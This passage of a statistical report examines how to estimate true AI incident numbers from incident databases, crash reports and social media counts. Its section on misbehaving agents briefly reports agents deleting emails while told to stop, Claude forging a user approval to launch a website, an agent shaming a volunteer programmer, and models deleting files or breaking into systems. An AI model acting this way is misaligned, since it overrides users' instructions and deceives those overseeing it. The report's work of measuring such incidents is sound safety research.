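The 45-day limit could also cause missed matches. AIM dates an incident by when the news report came out, while AIID and AIAAIC try to record when the incident happened. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm started and the date on the record, the recorded date was a median of 117 days later. Two records of a harm that took months to reach the news could therefore be dated more than 45 days apart and go unmatched, unless they cited the same article. A wider limit would catch more of these matches but would also wrongly match more separate events, such as two deepfake scams that used the same celebrity.

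*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects social media reports of AI systems misbehaving, uses a 60-day limit when deciding whether posts about the same product and the same kind of action describe one incident. It acknowledges that its method can miss duplicates and merge separate incidents.

Sometimes the entries don't describe comparable things. One AIID entry may cover a single suicide and another a company's statement about a large number of users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them covered by a few general stories. If AIAAIC had a separate entry for one person covered by such a story, it's unclear whether the two entries should count as a match.

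Another problem is that AI incidents can enter a database years after they happen. Legionnaires' disease fits the closed-population assumption fairly well, since patients reach a doctor, a laboratory or a hospital within a short time. If one AI incident database includes the late additions for 2025 and another doesn't yet, the overlap will be too small. Waiting a few years before comparing them would help, but the estimate would then be out of date.

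### Lists that depend less on the news

A second list can be small if it covers newsworthy and obscure incidents equally well. In the example with 10,000 incidents, suppose a complaints office hears about 5 percent of incidents, newsworthy or not. About 60 of its 500 cases would also be among the 1,200 in the first news database. The formula then gives 1,200 × 500 / 60 = 10,000, the true total. Chance variation in the overlap could still put the estimate anywhere from roughly 8,000 to 13,000. If newsworthy incidents were twice as likely as others to lead to a complaint, the estimate would drop to 6,500, which is too low but much closer than 3,000.

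Securities filings, in which American companies tell investors about their finances and risks, are one of the few alternative lists that researchers have compared with AIID. Chincholikar and Chawla took 307 AIID incidents involving 21 listed companies and searched the companies' filings for the following 12 months. The companies specifically disclosed only four incidents, and three more appeared only through a related legal consequence. An overlap of four is too small for a useful estimate, because their 95 percent interval for the disclosed share, 0.4 to 3.3 percent, would make the estimated total uncertain by a factor of about eight. The formula would also require a count of AI incidents that appear in the filings but not in AIID. The filings aren't independent of the news either, since the incidents in them tend to be expensive, such as Zillow's reported losses of about $304 million, or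 to have led to legal action.

Court records may be a better source. The AI Litigation Database, which Agarwal and Nene mention, follows AI-related cases from complaint to verdict, and some of these cases never make the news. But serious harms are more likely both to end up in court and to attract journalists, and reporters look for stories in court filings, so an estimate from court and news records would probably still be too low. It would also leave out people who don't know an AI system harmed them, since they have no reason to sue.

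Insurance claims depend less on publicity. A company that loses money to a deepfaked video call can file a claim even if no journalist hears about it. However, claims cover only insured losses. For this to work, insurers would also have to record whether AI was involved and let researchers match individual claims to news reports.

Regulators' files could include incidents that companies would never announce. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. Researchers would need access to individual reports, because they can't match a yearly total against the incidents in other databases.

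Company logs and complaints probably cover the most incidents that never reach the news. Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies rarely share them because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. A regulator or trusted researcher could confidentially match these with public databases and publish only the size of each list and of the overlap.

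Surveys of victims come closest to giving everyone who noticed a harm an equal chance of being counted, because researchers can choose whom to ask at random. But a survey would usually have almost no cases in common with a news database. If a survey found 50 victims of voice-cloning scams and one such scam in 1,000 reached AIID, probably none of the 50 cases would be in the database. The researchers would do better to scale up from the survey alone, as England did with swabs. They could also ask victims whether they told the police, their bank or a reporter, which would show where reports get lost.

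## Self-driving car crashes: a news-based count checked against mandatory reports

Unlike most kinds of AI harm, self-driving car crashes have a fuller record to compare with the news databases. Any company that tests self-driving cars on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and its cars' mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues, whose warning about inferring risk from incident counts appeared in the first section, used these reports to find out how much AIID's entries reveal about crashes.

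### Phases instead of totals

Abraham and colleagues want to identify the stage a type of harm has reached, rather than estimate the true number of incidents. Governments did something similar during the pandemic when they chose measures based on whether cases were accelerating or declining. The paper's six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

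The method corrects the incident count in three ways before assigning each month a phase. It scales up the most recent months to allow for incidents that haven't been reported yet, as in the COVID-19 nowcasts, divides the count by exposure, and then adjusts for public attention using data on Google searches. The phase depends on how high the corrected count is and whether it is rising.

For cars, the researchers skipped the adjustment for attention because they judged that bursts of media coverage are short and don't systematically bias reporting. They had mileage data only for December 2020 to November 2024, so they used raw counts for earlier years.

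AIID supplied 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57 percent of the months had none. With so few incidents, one or two entries can change a month's phase. Two of the six phases never occurred, and a small change to one threshold moved 26 of the 128 months between "endemic and mitigated" and "endemic and unmitigated".

### AIID against the collision reports

Between January 2019 and February 2025, AIID recorded 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123. Multiplying every AIID count by the same number doesn't change the correlation, so a constant correction factor could account for at most about 1.5 percent (0.123²) of the monthly variation in DMV collisions.

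Late reporting doesn't explain much of the mismatch. Shifting the AIID counts by two months gave the best correlation, but it was only 0.199, and Abraham and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from chance.

The phases didn't match either. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the two agreed in 15.3 percent of months, and 9.7 percent would be expected by chance. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

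(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

More than half of the disagreement was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in the first phase, and the DMV series was never in that phase. In the 39 other months, the two agreed 13 times. (The paper counts 85 months in all, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

Small monthly counts also lower the correlation, even when the reporting probability is constant. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has the same 6 percent chance of reaching AIID, figures close to the real averages. The expected correlation is then only about 0.37, because it is mostly luck whether a month has zero, one or two entries. With 74 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.123 is compatible with a true value as high as 0.34, just below 0.37. So the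 reporting probability probably does vary, but the evidence is weaker than the low correlation makes it seem. Yearly totals would be a fairer test of a constant correction factor, though six years is a short series.

The two records also cover different things. The DMV's reports cover collisions in California. The 75 AIID entries include the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, and incidents with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human is supposed to supervise. They also include allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its system could do, and a report of the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards wildfires. Correcting for missing reports should not make these entries match Californian collisions, so some of the disagreement comes from the difference in scope.

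Matching individual events would avoid the problem. The DMV data contain 793 collision reports, and an analyst could look for each one in AIID. The share found would be the reporting probability, and comparing it across years, companies and levels of damage would show whether a constant correction factor could work. Abraham and colleagues don't report such a match, but their figures imply a rough upper limit on the share. AIID has 39 incidents from the four years starting in December 2020. At about ten collisions a month, the DMV would have received around 480 reports in that time. Even if all 39 incidents were Californian collisions, AIID would have recorded about 8 percent of the collisions reported to the DMV, so the correction factor would be at least 12.

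### Delays, miles and the Cruise suspension

The average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays, meaning that the logarithm of the delay is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. In the fitted distribution, the median delay is about 17 days (e^2.84), about two-thirds of delays fall between 1 and 228 days, and one in twenty is longer than three years.

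The COVID-19 researchers could ignore delays of more than 45 days, but a month's count in AIID can keep growing for years. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months because they found that 95 percent of reports arrive within that time, but the share is 82 percent on their fitted curve. Scaling up recent counts also leaves the many months with no incidents at zero.

The researchers measured exposure using the mileage that companies reported to the DMV. The 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles come to 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell slightly over the four years while the raw count stayed flat, and they interpret this as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more danger. But neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

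The mileage also seems to be incomplete. The highest monthly total in the data, for all companies together, is 1.05 million miles in August 2023. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, reports 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, an average of 1.5 million a month. The DMV figures come from reports on testing, so they probably leave out much of Waymo's paid service. If so, the real incident rate in 2024 was lower than the estimate, and the decline may have been steeper. The collision reports could have a similar gap, which would make them a less complete benchmark than they appear.

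Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, provides the clearest sign that AIID's count can mislead. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company suspended its driverless service. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to nearly zero. But the AIID series was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to a spike in media coverage, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with their decision not to adjust for attention.

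The contrast is weaker than it sounds. A rise of 0.37 standard deviations is probably only about two extra incidents over six months, which could easily be chance. AIID's series also covers every company, while the drop to nearly zero is Cruise's alone. Still, someone watching only AIID would have had no hint that Cruise, which had one of California's two largest fleets, was having almost no crashes because it had taken its cars off the road.

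### Would experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a formula can't determine the phase from AIID's data, and that people who know the industry should judge it using the data. To show how this might work, they read the entries themselves without using the DMV reports. They set aside the Tesla incidents, noticed that the few incidents outside California came from small tests, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous. On that assumption, the number of incidents depends mainly on how much the cars drive. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident, in February 2016; Cruise's arrival, which they date from a collision in June 2022; and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

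This exercise hardly tests their conclusion. The readers were the researchers themselves, who knew how the industry had developed and had analysed the DMV data for the same paper. They didn't assign a phase to each month, so there is no agreement rate to compare with the formula's 15.3 percent. The nearest breaks their software found in the DMV series were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months from the dates they chose.

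They acknowledge that their turning points are changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. Because of their assumption about safety, they also could never have detected a fleet that was becoming more dangerous. A proper test would be to give AIID's entries to several experts who hadn't seen the DMV reports, ask each of them to assign phases, and check the answers. It would work best in a field whose history the experts didn't already know.

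### Crashes that human drivers don't report

Road-safety researchers routinely correct for missing reports when they compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Most of the missing reports are of human drivers' crashes. Two drivers who scrape bumpers in a car park often swap phone numbers without reporting the crash, while a robotaxi company has to report a similar bump to the government.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, publishes estimates of how many crashes never reach police records. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, give these figures for one year:

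| Crashes in 2019 | In police records | Not in police records | Share missing | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4.39 million | 6.50 million | 59.7% | 2.5 |
| Injury | 2.22 million | 1.04 million | 31.9% | 1.5 |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| All | 6.65 million | 7.55 million | 53.2% | 2.1 |

For injury crashes, the correction factor is 1 / (1 − 0.319), or about 1.5. Using a single factor for all crashes would underestimate the number of minor crashes and overestimate the number of fatal ones.

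These estimates started with NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, which collected details of 2,299 crashes. After weighting, about 30 percent of crashes had gone unreported, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 1981. But insurance companies had records of many more damaged vehicles than the survey implied. The survey alone put the unreported share of vehicles in damage-only crashes at 36 percent, and the insurance data helped raise it to about 60 percent. Blincoe and colleagues also increased the estimate for injuries, because the interviewers had recorded injuries in detail only for the person on the phone.

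So the correction for 2019 depends on what people remembered in 2009 and 2010, and on how much weight to give the insurers. It can't be applied to other countries either. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews studies of police records, including one that found French police recorded 37.7 percent of road casualties and another that found only 2.3 percent of non-fatal injuries treated in outpatient clinics in Hyderabad, India, reached the police.

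### The federal reports

The main source on robotaxi crashes is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025 the order covered practically any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions, for example, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. NHTSA then raised the damage threshold closer to the one police use, so a drop in reports after that month doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

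The order also produces duplicate records, because companies update their reports and two companies may have to report the same crash. General Motors and Cruise, for example, both reported each Cruise crash. For July 2021 to December 2024, Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a human was driving, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, leaving 736.

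Waymo cars with no driver inside accounted for 372 of these. They had driven 50 million miles that way, so the rate was about 7.4 reports per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. On these figures, Waymo's cars crash 83 percent more often than human drivers.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had already cautioned against this kind of comparison, since the company's own counts included contacts at less than two miles an hour and pedestrians who walked into parked cars. One remedy is to raise the human rate to include unreported crashes. Another is to reduce the Waymo count to crashes that a person would have reported. The choice makes an enormous difference:

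| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| Human rate raised, 30% of crashes missing | 7.4 | 5.8 | 28% higher |
| Human rate raised, 55% of vehicles missing | 7.4 | 9.1 | 18% lower |
| Waymo reports cut to those a person would report | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% lower |

The first three rows are simple arithmetic on the published figures. The second uses the 2010 telephone survey, and the third uses the estimate by Blincoe and colleagues that 55.4 percent of crashed vehicles don't appear in police records. Switching from the survey to the Blincoe estimate changes the result from Waymo crashing more often to crashing less often.

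Neither of these two rows is a fair comparison, though, because the federal reports include bumps so slight that a driver might not mention them in a survey or to an insurer. The last row is the result Teoh and colleagues got by reading the reports. It shouldn't be combined with a higher human rate, because that would correct for the same missing crashes twice.

### Which crashes would a person report?

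Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, read the written description of each of the 736 crashes. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and they discussed the crashes on which they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22 percent of the total.

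Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, 25 were classified as "yes" and 39 as "maybe". Counting both groups gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Counting only the "yes" crashes would give 0.5 per million miles, or 88 percent below the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues checked their answers against the reports' notes on police involvement. The police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes coded no, 42 percent of those coded maybe and 68 percent of those coded yes. The researchers think this means they overestimated how many crashes people would report. But the police were involved in roughly 180 crashes overall, including about 92 of the 577 coded no, and the researchers counted only 159 as reportable. This doesn't prove that 159 is too low, because police may be more likely to come to a stranded robotaxi than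 to an ordinary fender-bender. Raising the Waymo figure in proportion would change the result only from 68 percent lower to about 64 percent lower.

The researchers judged that 17 percent of Waymo's driverless reports were serious enough for a person to report. Only a large error in that estimate would reverse the result, because the share would have to be about 55 percent for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate.

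*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) shows how much the share can change with the definition. Jang had a language model read the federal reports and sort each crash into the categories NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang then applied two kinds of test for whether a person would have reported the crash. One checked for objective signs of severity, such as a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle or an injury above a certain level. The other was a written version of the reasonable-person question.

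Between 12 and 36 percent of the crashes from 2021 to 2024 passed, depending on the details. Even 36 percent would leave Waymo's rate about 35 percent below the human rate. However, Jang's shares cover all companies, so they may not fit Waymo's reports exactly.

Companies send a tow truck whenever a self-driving car can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is trivial. This is why, across all the reports, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The self-driving cars didn't come off worse, as they were usually the ones standing still. Counting any tow as a sign of severity made crashes while reversing look ten times as common among self-driving cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle needed it, no reversing crashes were left.

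Jang mainly asked which kinds of crash make up a larger or smaller share of crashes for self-driving cars than for human drivers. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company, but it can't show which group crashes more often. Two differences held under every definition. For self-driving cars, the share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, and the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The single-vehicle finding is better supported because Jang could check the model's answers against other fields in the federal data, which wasn't possible for the turning crashes.

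The study also exposed a weakness in relying on written descriptions, which the companies provide. Of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment recorded elsewhere in the report, the model judged 20 not reportable, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. The same happened with 18 of 241 injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every crash with a recorded deployment, but for most crashes a reader has little information beyond the operator's account.

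### Severe crashes and missing miles

Comparing only severe crashes makes the correction much less important. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss 34 percent of people with minor injuries, 6 percent of people with serious injuries and none with critical or fatal injuries. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) narrowed its public comparison to crashes with a serious injury, an airbag deployment or any reported injury, saying that these measure safety most directly.

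Waymo now reports results for 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer with an airbag deployment. The reduction in serious-injury crashes amounts to 55 crashes, from about 58 expected to about 3 actual. Under-reporting can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

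Waymo (2026) reported 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than its human benchmark up to March 2026. The trade newsletter EVwire says the benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. If Waymo used NHTSA's underreporting estimate of 32 percent, the reduction without the correction would still be about 74 percent.

Injury comparisons have another bias that correcting for reporting does not remove. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 percent of the more severe driverless crashes and 66 percent of comparable human ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 percent, which closed about two-fifths of the gap.

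The 68 percent figure averages over large differences between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent below in San Francisco and 3 percent above in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. These results may not hold for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

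Mengesha and colleagues tried to fill this gap by estimating the whole industry's mileage from Waymo's, which was about 170 million miles by December 2025. Waymo accounted for 49 percent of the miles in a trade association's count and 68 percent of the crash reports sent to NHTSA. They averaged the two shares and estimated about 300 million miles for all companies. The mileage share alone would give about 350 million, and the crash-report share about 250 million. The crash-report share isn't really suitable for calculating crash rates, because a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if all companies crash equally often per mile.

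## Deepfakes and misbehaving agents: adjusting for public attention

Robotaxi companies know how far their cars drive, but nobody knows how many deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people) exist, and no agency collects reports of all the harm they do. The same is true of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sorting email on their own) that lie to their users or ignore instructions. Researchers can count news stories and social media posts about both, but those counts also rise when public interest grows. Two groups have therefore tried to measure public interest and adjust for it.

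### Stars and searches

Abraham and colleagues also applied the method they had tested on self-driving cars to 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. They had no equivalent of miles driven, so they used stars, a kind of bookmark, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They added up the stars of eight popular programs for swapping faces or cloning voices, and halved each star's weight every 24 months after it was given because old programs fall out of use. They measured public attention with Google's monthly index of worldwide searches for "deepfake", which runs from 0 to 100.

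They then fitted this regression to the monthly counts:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

The exposure term has no coefficient, so doubling the exposure doubles the incidents in the model. The two time terms let the number of incidents per unit of exposure follow a smooth curve over the years. The coefficient b₃ describes how many more incidents AIID records when searches are high, at a given date and level of exposure. Because deepfake incidents come in bursts, the researchers used a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution does.

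In the fitted model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on the index, goes with 1.88 times as many recorded incidents. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), but it could still be large. The paper's standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, so a rise of that size could go with slightly fewer recorded incidents or about four times as many. The researchers also note that their model somewhat overstates the uncertainty. A standard correction would lower the p-value to roughly 0.025, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

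Even a precise estimate of b₃ would be hard to interpret, because incidents cause searches as well as the other way round. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people looked up "deepfake" because of a real incident. If real harm and searches rise together, adjusting for searches removes some of the real harm from the estimate along with the effect of publicity.

GitHub stars show how many programmers found a program interesting, which may have little to do with how many people use it to defraud or humiliate someone. They also leave out commercial services. TIME cites one estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Those images postdate the study's data, but they would not have added any stars to the eight programs.

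Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the star index to run from 10 to 100, which can distort the ratios the regression depends on. If the weighted stars grew a hundredfold between the lowest month and the highest, the rescaled index shows only tenfold growth, and the model attributes the rest to something else.

### A break in March 2022

For each month, the researchers subtracted the log of the expected count from the log of the observed count and called the difference "excess risk". An algorithm then divided the series into stretches with different averages, with a penalty for each extra division. The main result was a break in March 2022. Excess risk averaged below zero before the break and 0.43 standard deviations above zero in the 43 months after. The raw count did not rise sharply until 2023, so Abraham and colleagues argue that their adjustment revealed the change a year earlier. They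 conclude that deepfake harm went from dormant to endemic and remained so.

The break is weaker evidence than it looks because the expected count already includes the time curve, which removes any smooth growth in incidents per unit of exposure before the algorithm starts. The break shows only that incidents were below a smooth curve for some years and above it later. It doesn't measure how much more dangerous deepfake tools became, since the curve may have absorbed most of that increase.

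AIID also recorded very few early incidents, only 0.2 to 0.3 a month before the break (about 14 in five years) and about ten between October 2021 and December 2022. The exact date of the break therefore depends on a handful of news stories. The paper links the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but in its own list of programs it describes Roop as setting off a viral explosion in 2023.

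To test the result, the researchers varied the half-life of the stars, the assumed burstiness of the counts and the penalty for extra divisions. The pattern of low risk followed by high risk was fairly stable, but the date of the change moved. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months, the main break fell in February 2022. With a half-life of 24 months, it fell in September 2021, although the main analysis used the same half-life and got March 2022. With a lower penalty, the algorithm found five stretches. Excess risk rose most in October 2021, but its average didn't rise above zero until January 2023, when the raw count also began to climb quickly.

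In the version with five stretches, the last runs from February to September 2025, when AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the series. But stars had grown so much that excess risk was close to average, and the six-phase scheme classified those months as "rare and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues say it's an open question whether the risk had fallen or the exposure index had just grown faster than the incident count.

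All of these checks use the same two proxies. If GitHub stars are a poor measure of deepfake use, changing the half-life won't fix that, and every version of the analysis could give the same wrong answer. A more useful check would replace the stars with a measure such as visits to face-swapping websites or downloads of face-swapping apps, and replace the searches with the number of news articles about deepfakes. The break would be more convincing if it also appeared with those proxies.

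The small counts matter even more in the paper's policy evaluations. The paper reports that risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002), and presents this as evidence that action by platforms works. The comparison covers three months on either side of the update, and at the rates AIID was recording incidents, those six months would have contained one or two deepfake incidents in total.

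### Asking people whether it happened to them

Surveys of victims avoid both proxies because they don't depend on journalists and have a known denominator, the number of people asked. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about deepfake pornography, and 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said they had been victims. The survey therefore found more victims of one kind of deepfake than AIID had entries for all kinds in eight and a half years.

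The 2.2 percent figure could well be too high, because a few careless answers can greatly inflate an estimate of something rare. If 1 percent of people who had never been victims ticked the wrong box, they would account for nearly half of it. But the gap is so wide that this hardly matters for the comparison with AIID. In a country with 50 million adults, 2.2 percent would be 1.1 million people. Even if nine out of ten of them were mistaken, that country alone would have 110,000 victims, or about 370 for each of AIID's 296 entries worldwide.

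Survey figures for fraud are less reliable. In 2023, McAfee asked about 7,000 adults in seven countries whether they had encountered a scam that used a cloned voice, and 10 percent said it had happened to them. McAfee sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about scams. Most people who get a strange phone call also have no way of knowing whether software produced the voice. A survey can therefore count people who lost money to impostors much more reliably than it can count how many of them were deceived by AI.

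Surveys count people, but a database entry can cover an event with many victims. In September 2026, AIM added an entry about New York authorities shutting down 12 deepfake pornography sites, which the OECD says featured about 1,200 victims. A survey that reached all of them would find about 1,200 cases where AIM has one. A correction factor calculated from a survey therefore depends on both the number of unreported events and the number of victims per event, so it would change if the typical deepfake site featured more victims.

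Asking the same survey questions every year would help more than making a single year's estimate more accurate. If careless answers are about equally common each year, they add roughly the same amount to every result, so they would be unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 4 percent. Wider awareness could still lead more people to discover or recognise deepfakes of themselves, but the result wouldn't depend on how many of them reached a reporter.

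### Screenshots of misbehaving agents

The closest thing to a running count of misbehaviour by AI agents comes from posts on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for evidence of scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't want. It also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring instructions. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Anthropic's Claude wrote itself a fake message from the user approving the launch of a website.

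For *Scheming in the wild*, the Centre's researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored these from 0 to 9 for how well they documented a real case, and 895 scored at least 5. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

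The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. This was much faster than the growth in the researchers' two measures of general attention to misbehaving AI. Reports that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479.

It is tempting to divide 4.9 by 1.7 and conclude that true incidents grew by a factor of 2.9. In the terms of the first section, the recorded count is the number of true incidents multiplied by the chance that someone posts convincing evidence of one. Dividing by 1.7 gives the growth in true incidents only if that chance also grew by a factor of 1.7. The posts can't show whether it did. And to get from growth in incidents to growth in danger, one also has to divide by the growth in use:

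| Growth in the chance of a convincing post | Growth in true incidents | Growth per use, if use doubled | Growth per use, if use quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 times | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.7 times | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4.9 times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Values below 1 mean that agents became safer per use. None of the rows in the table seems absurd. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including the open-source OpenClaw, so it is quite possible that use doubled or quadrupled.

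The chance of a convincing post may have grown faster than the number of related posts. Most of the 183,420 reports were vague complaints, jokes or weak evidence, which take little effort to post. Documenting an incident takes more effort, and people may do it more often once they have seen others get attention for it. One agent wrote a blog post shaming a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, and a developer who has read about that may be quicker to take a screenshot when her own agent misbehaves. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, so slightly better screenshots could have lifted many more posts over the threshold without any change in the agents.

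The 2.9 figure may also be too low, because real incidents prompt people to post jokes and complaints as well, so part of the growth in related posts may come from growth in incidents. Dividing by that growth removes some of the increase the researchers wanted to measure. The researchers list more capable models, wider use and changes in reporting as possible explanations, and they say their method can't reliably track how prone models are to scheme.

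### The summer of 2026

The Centre has since turned the project into a running count called the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the August update. By 9 August the total had reached 1,664.

Newspapers correctly reported that incidents had almost doubled in a month, but they left out the spring. The count peaked at 10.5 incidents a day in March, fell by half to 5.3 a day in June, and rose to 9.9 a day in July. It passed the March peak in the 30 days to 7 August, at 11.3 a day. Changes in what people posted, or in what the search picked up, are at least as plausible an explanation as agents improving in the spring and getting worse in the summer. It seems unlikely that agents' true incidents halved by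 June while more people were using them.

In July there was also both a new model and a lot of publicity. Late that month, Fortune (2026) reported that developers said OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 was deleting their files without being asked. In early August, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, reported that several cases of models breaking into real systems had surfaced over the previous few weeks. A model that deletes files causes real incidents, while headlines about rogue AI encourage people to post about incidents they might otherwise have ignored, and these two effects can't be separated using the monthly total.

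The Centre says that its count is probably too low, since it includes an incident only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of the people who posted about incidents in 2026 were software developers, and that a growing share of incidents are in the more severe categories. That share may have grown because behaviour got worse, or because people became bored with minor cases and stopped posting them. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry in AIM, records the 300-odd incidents of July as one incident.

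Counts for older models would help separate changes in behaviour from changes in publicity. Suppose a model hasn't changed since January and people use it as much as before, but posts about its misbehaviour double in July. The most likely explanation is that people have become more willing to post. Dividing the growth in posts about a new model by the growth for the old one would be a better correction than dividing by general chatter, because both count posts about the same kind of event. The control is imperfect because users may give even an old model riskier tasks over time, and only its developer knows exactly how much people use it.

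Researchers could also measure directly the chance that a user who sees an incident posts about it, by asking a random sample of people who use agents whether an agent had disobeyed or deceived them in the past month and whether they had posted about it. If 100 of 1,000 users had seen an incident and 2 of those had posted, the chance would be about 2 percent. Repeating the survey would show whether that chance was rising. A real survey would need to be much larger, because an estimate based on only 2 posts would be very rough. Neither method would find incidents that users never noticed, which would have to come from developers' own logs.

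### Side effects in the news

*Scheming in the wild* compares its data with the Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients and doctors in Britain report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulators who run such schemes have long dealt with reports that follow publicity.

An extreme example comes from New Zealand. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, moved production to another country. The new tablets contained the same drug but looked different and had different inactive ingredients. According to *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from Eltroxin in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, so the monthly rate rose about 2,000-fold. Tests found nothing wrong with the tablets. Some of the same researchers later found that reports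 rose after television coverage, particularly reports of the symptoms that the programmes had mentioned.

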